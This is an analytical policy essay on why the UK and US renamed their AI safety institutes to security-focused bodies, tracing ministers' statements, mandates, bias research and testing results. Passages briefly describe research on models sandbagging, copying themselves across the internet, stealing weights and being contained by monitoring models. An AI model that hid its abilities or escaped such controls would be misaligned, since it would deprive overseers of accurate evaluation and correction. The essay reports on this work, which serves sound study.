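Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. Both repeated the speech's warning about loss of control, but the statement made the change sound smaller than the press release had. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of British AI policy from that day. In the statement on the UK Parliament website, Kyle wrote that national security would "continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He may not have meant anything by the difference, since the letter from Kyle (2025) kept the press release's wording on bias.

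### Existing work, Washington or growth?

Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its days as a taskforce, backed Kyle's account. The UK government quoted him as saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Much of the record supports him. A year before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations. It listed misuse first and chose two areas to study: chemical and biological capabilities, and cyberattacks. Its first technical post on model evaluations, announced in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* of May 2024, covered both areas along with safeguards and autonomous systems.

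This doesn't explain the timing, though. If "safety" had been the wrong word since November 2023, ministers could have changed it earlier. Labour had already been in office for seven months when the name changed.

The timing fits better with a wish to stay close to Washington. A few days before the Munich speech, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Sixty nations endorsed it, according to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Meyer thought the renaming appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump.

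Kyle's choice to exclude freedom of speech supports this reading. The institute had not planned to study it. Its 2023 testing priorities did not mention freedom of speech, although they gave large-scale disinformation campaigns as one example of the misuse it would test for. But some American conservatives feared that "AI safety" would lead to work on speech.

The evidence that Britain changed the name to please Washington is circumstantial. Kyle did not mention the Trump administration in the speech, the letter or the statement, and he praised only American companies, for taking security risks seriously. The British government gave its own reasons for not signing the Paris summit declaration, which were national security and concerns about "global governance". Kyle also told his Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs", which he did not need to say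 if he only wanted to please Washington.

The government also presented the change as good for growth, starting with the title of the press release. In the same release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's model, Claude, could improve public services. The government's Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement, which was not exclusive, and the government mentioned no financial terms. Kyle argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, so "security and innovation go hand in hand". *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, an article in the trade magazine Computing, was more suspicious and described the announcement as further evidence that Britain, like America, would seek growth through innovation unhampered by regulation.

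But the UK government had also used growth to argue for the institute under its old name, writing in the 2023 launch paper that improving the safety of advanced AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The growth agenda can explain why ministers wanted to reassure investors, and perhaps why Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but it doesn't obviously explain why they would think "security" more reassuring than "safety".

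The institute's earlier work made "security" a plausible name. American politics better explains the date of the change and the sentence on bias and free speech, although none of Kyle's documents confirms this.

### The work before the renaming

Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". That promise is easier to check than his motives, because the institute published plans and results before and after the renaming.

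The strongest evidence against him and Hogarth is a pair of experiments on bias that the AI Safety Institute described in February 2024. In one, its researchers repeated an earlier study of image generators with a wider range of newer models. The newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some still produced people with mostly non-white faces.

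The institute designed the other experiment itself. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, then had a language model play the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs, which stood for social class. One of the invented teenagers liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, one model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and work as a historian in only 4%. If they were less affluent, diplomacy fell to 13% and historian rose to 74%. The researchers chose career advice because it could affect someone's future earnings, which many earlier tests of bias could not show.

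The institute's work covered more than security. One of the document's three case studies was about bias, and the other two were about misuse and autonomous systems. The institute had also recruited Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts. In a review of its first year, the AI Security Institute named "the impacts on society" as one of five targets of its tests, and said it had evaluated 16 models. According to Meyer, it had also invited grant applications on societal topics. Meyer's examples of the institute's societal concerns include AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces bias in emergency services.

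Yet the institute was already moving away from bias. In the same document of February 2024, the AI Safety Institute said it would build on the career experiment with studies of realistic users, focusing on psychological effects and changes in what people believe. When it announced its first technical results three months later, it did not mention societal impacts. Kyle was therefore partly right that bias was not at the centre of the work. But researchers had been free to return to the subject until he, as a minister, publicly ruled it out.

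### What the institute added, dropped and renamed

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, three months after the renaming. The agenda covers far more than Kyle's list of weapons and crimes.

| Topic | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Misuse workstream, with some published test scores | "Dual-use science", with details withheld from the agenda | Kept under another title |
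| Cyberattacks | Misuse workstream | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025, then harder simulated networks | Expanded |
| Other crime | Scattered examples, such as phishing and fake online personas | Criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Added |
| Bias | Experiments on images and career advice | Absent from the agenda | Dropped |
| Persuasion and psychological harm | Part of societal impacts | "Human influence" | Kept under another title |
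| Disruption of institutions and the economy | Effects on democracy and trust among the 2023 priorities | "Societal resilience" | Expanded |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems workstream | Autonomous systems, plus a control team | Expanded |
| Alignment | General promise of fundamental safety research | Alignment team and a grant programme | Expanded |

On chemical and biological weapons, the main change is that the institute explains less of its work. In 2024 it reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. In the 2025 agenda it declined to describe this work at all. It still publishes on the subject, however. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers its tests of more than 30 frontier systems, in areas including chemistry and biology.

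Criminal misuse is the clearest addition to the institute's work. For one early test, researchers wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that a model's training to refuse is weak, but it doesn't show that the answers would help a criminal more than a search engine would. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the tests so far used only text and single questions.

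This work was still new in July 2025, when the institute was advertising for someone to lead it, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). Three months after Kyle listed child sexual abuse material among the risks the team was already focused on, the agenda called it "one emerging area we are exploring". That makes his phrase about priorities they had "always focussed on" hard to accept in this case.

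The agenda has no section on bias, but one of its plans under "human influence" resembles the 2024 career experiment, which tested whether a model treated rich and poor teenagers differently. The plan is to study whether a model's advice on health, relationships or careers leaves users better or worse off. Such a study could still detect unequal treatment, but only if its designers chose to compare groups.

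The institute still covers other societal harms under new names. "Societal resilience", which it called a new activity for 2025, covers people relying too heavily on AI, unreliable outputs that endanger health, job losses that threaten economic stability, and failures in critical infrastructure. Meyer was therefore wrong to say that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks". The terms "human influence" and "societal resilience" have not entirely replaced "societal impacts". An undated job advertisement under the name AI Security Institute describes a Societal Impacts team that studies psychological harm and trust in information, as well as crime and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information).

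Work on loss of control grew most clearly. Researchers had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and planned tests for "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly. A control team was working on ways to contain models that might not share their developers' aims, for example by having one model monitor another. The team built realistic imitations of developers' computer systems to test these safeguards.

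The alignment team asked whether developers could instead build models that never attempt harm. It started with honesty, because a dishonest model could conceal its other faults. Part of its approach is to look for mathematical proofs that a model must have a certain property if its training has fully converged, and then for evidence that real training does converge. The day after the agenda appeared, the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* said that no known technical safeguard would be reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. This concern is much closer to the old fears about superintelligent machines than to fraud or child abuse images.

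Thian called the renaming a shift from a "preventive" to a "defensive" stance, away from building reliable and ethical systems. The control and alignment programmes are evidence against this, since both aim to prevent models from doing harm. Thian's description better fits the loss of the work on bias.

The grants followed a similar pattern, funding work on both misuse and loss of control under the new name. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted that, before the renaming, the government had committed £4 million to research on AI risks, due to rise to £8.5 million. In March 2025 the institute launched a Challenge Fund, which the technology trade association techUK (2025) described as aimed at preventing misuse. It also runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. The institute's *Our priority research areas* tells applicants that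 it funds work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems".

By the end of 2025, the AI Security Institute was no longer saying that nothing had changed. In its review of the year, it wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". Its remit had narrowed on bias, but it was doing more work on crime, control and alignment than before.

### What it does now

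No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to the institute. The institute also reported that in May 2026 a newer version of the model solved The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Both simulations used small, undefended networks to which the testers had already given the model access.

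By Constantin's account, GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, solved the Zero Energy range, which was supposed to be much harder, in all 11 runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time and two-fifths of the money. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

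A model that can take over a well-protected network without human help is useful to a criminal, and it would also be harder to contain if it acted against its own operator. The institute had seen this connection by May 2025, when its autonomous systems researchers planned to work with the cyber team to test whether a model could break into a developer's computers and steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the report on Zero Energy, came from a single "Cyber and Autonomous Systems team". The renamed institute's most prominent test therefore provides evidence about loss of control as well as national security.

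Kyle's instruction to test open models has also produced results. He had said the government couldn't discuss them publicly, but in 2026 the AI Security Institute published a comparison of open and closed models' cyber skills. In its private tests in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The gap had since narrowed, but the researchers cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in skill by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

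Other work the AI Security Institute published in 2026 has little to do with national security. In April it published research on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A May report examined whether AI systems will become harder for people to oversee as the systems improve. In June the institute released RealityTest, which measures whether a system discloses that it is an AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. Titles can also make work sound less related to security than it is. The institute filed a study of AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime under "Societal Resilience", according to a copy of its news feed.

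The institute, too, still uses the word "safety". In its December 2025 trends report, it described itself as "dedicated to AI safety and security research", and it announced its 2026 partnership with Microsoft as a way to strengthen "frontier AI safety".

The institute's leadership reflects both interests. Before de Zoete, its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly Chief AI Officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. According to the AI Security Institute, its research director was still Summerfield, whom it had hired to study societal impacts, and its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning pioneer who has warned about loss of control. The institute's own website lists it as part of the science and technology department, but its GOV.UK page lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government.

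### Was this securitisation?

International relations scholars use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a security threat to win priority for it. Ole Wæver coined the term, and he and Barry Buzan developed the idea with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A government can treat migration as a question of jobs and housing, for example, or as a threat to the nation. If it persuades people that migration is a threat, it can spend money faster and set aside rules that would normally restrain it.

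In the full theory, a speaker with some authority must claim that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a people, and that it justifies measures beyond ordinary politics. Buzan and his co-authors called this claim a "securitising move", which becomes securitisation only if the audience accepts it. The threat can be real, because the theory is about how people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. Wæver was still wary of the process and generally preferred to return issues to normal debate.

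Kyle's speech has many features of a securitising move. Speaking as a minister at a security conference, he described risks to the British people, "their way of life" and their country's sovereignty. He cited the institute's findings as evidence, including that testers could get around the safeguards of every model they had examined. But he asked for almost no exceptional measures. Companies would still cooperate voluntarily, and the plan to outlaw AI tools designed to make child abuse images was ordinary criminal legislation. The institute's secrecy was not new either, as it had kept its testing methods confidential and restricted sensitive results a year earlier.

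The founding of the institute in 2023 arguably fits the theory better. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, opened the launch paper by calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Within months of that release, the government had set up a £100 million taskforce, and Sunak had spoken of weapons, terrorism and humanity losing control. He did all this in the name of "safety". But he refused to rush into regulation, so the exceptional measures were limited to spending money and acting quickly.

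Securitisation, in the everyday sense, fits the British case quite well, because researchers could describe some work in the language of security much more easily than other work. The Alignment Project asks applicants how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security". Someone working on the mathematics of honest AI can answer that without changing their research. Studies of job losses and overreliance could likewise go under "resilience", next to threats to critical infrastructure. The researchers may simply have adopted their ministers' vocabulary, and might have received the same support without it.

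A model that steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy, as in the career-advice experiment, may do them lasting harm, but nobody could easily present that harm as a threat to the country's survival. Kyle had also put bias among the questions that scientists should leave to politicians.

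## How did "safety" become a liability in Washington?

In December 2023 Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). The order, which Biden had signed at the end of October, listed disinformation and discrimination among the dangers of AI. It contained no instruction to censor speech, but many conservatives suspected that officials who worked on either problem would end up policing opinion. Over the next 18 months their suspicion spread from the order to the institute and its name.

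### Opponents and supporters in 2024

The Republican Party (2024) put Trump's promise in its election platform in July. It called Biden's order "dangerous" and said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans wanted AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. The two-sentence passage doesn't mention AI safety or the institute. In the platform's next item, the party promised "Freedom, Prosperity and Safety in Space", so it didn't object to the word "safety" itself.

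Three weeks later Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the institute. The committee was voting on the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. Cruz said the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and big technology companies, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. He complained that Biden had put NIST in charge of guiding the standards agencies would use to regulate AI. He also objected to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental effects and "systemic biases" among the risks. He warned that China was happy to let Congress "do the work of handicapping the American AI industry for it", according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

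Some of this criticism did not apply to the institute, since the bill only had it write voluntary guidelines. Cruz's example of a left-wing agenda came from NIST's risk guidance, and the framework behind that guidance had listed safety and fairness separately. However, Harris had launched the institute with a speech about biased facial recognition. A senator who accepted her definition of "safety" had good reason to expect the institute to work on bias.

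The committee rejected several of Cruz's amendments but adopted at least one. According to MeriTalk, the adopted amendment would have made the White House science office tell agencies not to issue AI guidance claiming that one race or sex was superior, or that the United States was fundamentally racist or sexist. The newsletter Transformer quoted wording that went further and would have stopped agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way".

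The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. Its sponsors included three Republicans, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, more than 45 organisations had written in support, warning that without such an institute the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries". Cruz and the institute's supporters both appealed to international competition, but disagreed about whether the institute would help or hurt America.

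In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to pass a law before the end of the year. Their letter, organised by the Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ITI and ARI (2024)), used the word "safety" six times. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The signatories endorsed both the Senate bill and a House bill led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. The House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, already had a title without "safety" before the election (Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024)). Congress passed neither bill, which left the institute's future to the next president.

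### The new administration's wording

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. The new order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It doesn't use the word "safety", but it lists national security as one of the purposes of that dominance, along with human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

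Order 14179 directed three of the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy, which agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind. It did not mention the institute. Officials who saw the institute as a source of "engineered social agendas" could have closed it as an obstacle to the new policy, while those who valued its weapons-related tests could have kept it for national security. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that the order was a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, and that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies.

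In Paris on 11 February, Vice President Vance said he preferred to talk about "AI opportunity", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, which would depend on reliable power plants and chip factories.

He also complained that large companies asked for "safety regulations" to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' right to free speech. He linked the two complaints by suggesting that the "massive players" who wanted to control what people thought were often the ones demanding regulation.

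Vance objected to caution, regulation and content moderation, but he left room for most of what the institute's testers did. He said it was right to protect a child from a predator online but wrong to stop an adult from reading an opinion that the government considered misinformation. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window".

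Some of Vance's admirers put his argument less carefully, claiming that too much concern for safety led directly to censorship. The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, praised him for telling Europe to replace "a regressive overemphasis on AI safety", and said he believed that excessive caution "fuels ideological censorship". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of "risk-averse, speech-limiting" regulation. Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, made a similar connection while investigating the Future of Privacy Forum, which had helped create an AI bill in Texas. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* called it a "woke AI nonprofit" and associated Biden's approach to regulation with "policing speech and embedding DEI principles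 in AI code".

### Threatened cuts and quieter support

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. Under her, the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She wrote that its future was "bright", but the administration's plans for it were still unclear, according to a report in Insurance Journal (2025). None of its staff took part in the Paris summit the following week.

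Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. The cuts would fall on probationary employees, usually those in their first year. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the AI Safety Institute seemed "effectively done for" because most of its staff were probationary.

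The word "safety" does little to explain this threat, since a young institute with a different name would have been just as exposed. Trump's cost-cutting unit, led by Elon Musk, was dismissing probationary workers across the government, and the semiconductor programme was in as much danger as the institute. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, dismissed 170 people the same month, though about half soon got their jobs back.

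The institute's defenders talked mostly about weapons and China. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to detect nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

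On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, far fewer than Axios had first reported. Of the 73, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices. None were technical staff, according to Axios (2025), so the institute's testers apparently kept their jobs in this round.

More support came on 6 March, when the AI Innovators Alliance (2025), a new coalition of entrepreneurs, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. MacKenzie's *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST* listed the AI Safety Institute among the programmes the letter supported. The signatories included start-up founders, which is some evidence against Vance's view that safety mainly served big incumbents. However, Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation had sent the letter, so it was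 also part of an organised campaign.

Four days later, eight trade associations and advocacy groups sent Lutnick another letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). Five of the eight had signed the October letter five months earlier, which asked Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent and used "safety" six times. The new letter did not use the word or name the institute. These five groups now thought they could defend the institute's work better by leaving out its name. The eight groups defended "NIST's work in AI", credited Trump's first administration with starting it, and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". They warned that cutting NIST would weaken America's lead in AI.

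Three House Democrats and 19 colleagues also protested, asking Lutnick on 2 April to explain the dismissals (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues*, 2025).

The March and April letters came too late to explain why NIST spared its technical staff on 3 March. They may have influenced what Lutnick did with the institute later, but he already thought well of NIST. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had called it "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach to AI, based on standards the rest of the world would follow. The institute could fit into that plan without much change to its testing.

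### What Lutnick kept

Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses "safety" only in the institute's old name and "national security" four times.

Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". His choice of "national security" is puzzling, because Republicans had previously accused Biden of imposing left-wing ideas in the name of AI safety. Lutnick gave no example of censorship or regulation. The closest thing to a national security regulation was a part of Biden's order that required developers of very powerful models to report their tests to the government, and Trump had already revoked it.

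Lutnick then said that these standards would no longer limit innovators, and promised that the centre would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He gave national security as a reason for the centre's work two sentences after attacking it as a pretext. The two statements are consistent if he meant that the previous administration had misused a legitimate concern, but he never says how the centre will tell a legitimate standard from a pretext. His statement is therefore better evidence of whom he wanted to please than of what the centre would do.

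The list of tasks is more informative. The table compares it with the goals Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, published in May 2024 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, and with MeriTalk's summary of the institute's first tasks.

| Subject | Safety institute, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
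| Testing | Test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks" | Test for threats to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept, but narrower |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Guidelines | How to evaluate models and reduce risks | How to measure and improve the security of AI systems | Kept, with "security" in place of "safety" |
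| Standards | Fill the gap in standard measures for frontier AI | Help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept |
| Synthetic content | Authenticate content and detect AI-generated material | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Research | Advance the science of AI safety | Work with industry on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI | Kept, with a more commercial purpose |
| Outside partners | Industry, universities and civil society | Industry, as its "primary point of contact" in government | Civil society and universities dropped |
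| Other agencies | Improve national coordination | Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept and made specific |
| Foreign governments | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure US dominance of standards | Replaced |
| Rival countries' AI | Not among the published goals | Assess its capabilities, spread, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |

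The testing changed less than the new name suggests. Defence officials had been interested in CAISI's priorities, weapons and cyberattacks, from the start. The word "demonstrable" could exclude some work on loss of control, which sceptics regard as a speculative risk. But testers often can't know whether a risk is demonstrable until they have looked for it, and Lutnick introduces his examples with "such as", so other risks may also qualify.

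The institute's international role changed most. Raimondo had wanted American scientists to work with other governments on shared methods. Lutnick wanted the centre to defend American companies against those governments' rules, which is closer to trade diplomacy than measurement. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* also identified this role as new, but reported that testing and guidance would continue.

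### A new label or new priorities?

Carson told MacKenzie that the institute's continued mission reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. He praised the administration for understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", almost the same words Peter Kyle had used in Munich in February. MacKenzie added that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun under Trump. That was exaggerated, because the plan the trade groups cited from Trump's first term, published in August 2019, was about technical standards. Like the trade groups' letter, the claim gave the new administration a reason to regard the work as its own.

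Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School took the opposite view a month later. Carvao (2025) wrote that the "one-letter shift" from AISI to CAISI marked a deeper change in national priorities, away from reducing long-term risks and holding AI accountable to the public, and towards innovation, speed and global competition. He argued that the names of institutions reflect how people understand their purpose.

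The comparison of mandates supports Carson on testing and Carvao on much of the rest. A scientist who tested whether models could help with bioweapons could have continued the same work. A civil rights group that had expected to be consulted would not have been on the list of partners, and a foreign institute's American colleagues might have argued against its government's laws. But Carvao's description of the old institute is generous, since the institute could not hold any developer accountable and Raimondo had already presented safety as good for innovation.

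### Kratsios and the "hijacked" agency

The administration kept complaining about the institute after renaming it. On 24 July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a technology trade association that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and "turned it into a safety model evaluation agency". FedScoop's *Kratsios: NIST needs ‘to go back to basics’* reports that he objected to "x-risk evals", tests for existential risks to humanity, and said, "I think we kind of lost our way there."

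Kratsios made a serious case that NIST's job was to work out how to measure AI models and publish good standards, so that companies in each industry could run their own tests. A hospital and a bank need different tests, and NIST could help both by defining what makes a test reliable, as it has done in many other fields. But the argument is weaker for bioweapons or cyberattacks, where testers may need secret information that companies don't have, and where a company has an interest in passing its own test.

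Kratsios seems to have objected to the purpose of the old institute's tests more than to testing itself. In *OSTP Director Discusses American AI Export Stack, Safety Institute Rebranding*, Collins (2025) reports that he said the new centre would measure and evaluate models, while accusing the old one of focusing too much on guardrails and holding back innovation. The administration's plans also included testing. Lutnick had given the centre the job of leading evaluations seven weeks before Kratsios spoke. The day before his remarks, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended building more national security evaluations.

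Kratsios also described the institute's purpose selectively. Even the duties of Paul Christiano, whom critics associated with fears of extinction, focused on national security. A year earlier, Cruz had associated the institute with misinformation and systemic bias. Biden's officials had defined "safety" so broadly that each man could find something in it to oppose without addressing the tests for weapons that the Trump administration wanted to keep.

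### Why was NIST still removing the word in 2026?

The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost another year, until it became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. This group of outside organisations had begun work with NIST in 2024 with about 200 partners. According to The National, NIST said the new name would "reflect the group's newly expanded goals" of AI innovation and adoption, and that reorienting the group would help carry out Trump's Action Plan.

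Part of the reason was probably administrative. The consortium was still named after an institute that had been renamed eleven months earlier. Its members have formal research agreements with NIST, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). NIST therefore had a practical reason to change the name, goals and agreements together. This explains some of the delay, but NIST could have started making these changes in June 2025.

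NIST's reference to the Action Plan suggests that it was also bringing an older programme into line with the president's policy. The consortium's new work includes promoting American AI technology and supporting the use of AI in science, and "safety" doesn't describe either well. NIST also had little to gain from keeping the word after it lost staff in 2025 and the president's science adviser said the agency had been "hijacked". NIST did not mention this pressure, so its influence can only be inferred.

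The consortium's six new task groups cast doubt on the idea that NIST was purging the subjects that "safety" had covered. One works on chemical and biological security, and another on labelling data about AI risks. A third is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, so NIST kept "bias", the word at the centre of Cruz's complaint, even though it removed "safety" from the consortium's title.

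## What became of the work on bias?

Britain told its institute not to work on bias, while US officials kept using the word but changed its meaning. At the start of 2025, NIST still used it mainly to mean unfair treatment of people because of their race, sex or age. By the autumn, CAISI was publishing scores for how often Chinese models repeated the claims of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

### The research agreements of March 2025

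In early March 2025, three months before Lutnick renamed the institute, NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a new version of their research agreement. The consortium included more than 280 organisations by NIST's count.

*Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired story reposted by EMEA Tribune, compared the old and new agreements. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", which closely follows the wording of Trump's January 2025 order. It also cut tasks on labelling synthetic content and tracing the origin of content. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to B&T's *Trump wants America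 first AI in a bid to remove AI safety*.

Wired's account supports only the claim that NIST stopped asking for this expertise. A university in the consortium could still study whether hiring models discriminate against women, but it could no longer cite a request from NIST. Some retellings made the change sound like a ban. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that NIST had instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives.

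The institute itself had done little work on bias. Its joint tests with the British in late 2024, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The main effect of the new agreement was therefore that outsiders were no longer invited to work on bias, since there was little testing to end. But NIST dropped fairness while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

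### From discrimination to ideology

The White House made the new meaning general policy in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. In a section on free speech and American values, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework.

The instruction did not mention fairness, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. But NIST had defined fairness partly in terms of equity and had advised organisations to prioritise diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risks. The instruction could be read narrowly, as requiring little more than a change to the advice about teams, or broadly, as also requiring NIST to rewrite its definition of fairness. The White House set no deadline for the revision, and because the framework is voluntary, companies could keep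 using the old text.

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the same day. It sets two conditions for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. DEI is the order's main example of an ideology that distorts answers.

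In one of his examples, Trump complained that a model had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for people of other races. A traditional fairness audit could test for this by changing only the race in the request, the method UK AISI used in its career experiment. The order therefore kept the concern about unequal treatment by race, but Trump presented such treatment as a product of left-wing ideology. The earlier NIST agreement had allowed for any cause, including old injustices reflected in the training data.

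The order's purchasing rules came into force before any revision of the framework. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued them in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply documents about their models, such as summaries of how they were built and tested, and must give users a way to report biased answers. The rules rely on these documents and on contract terms, and don't require models to pass a standard government test of neutrality. According to NIST, CAISI has since agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI for federal use. This could bring CAISI closer to the work on neutrality.

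### What CAISI tested in DeepSeek

The same section of the Action Plan also gave CAISI a political test to run, which was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with CCP talking points. Two weeks earlier, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments were already putting a standard set of questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line.

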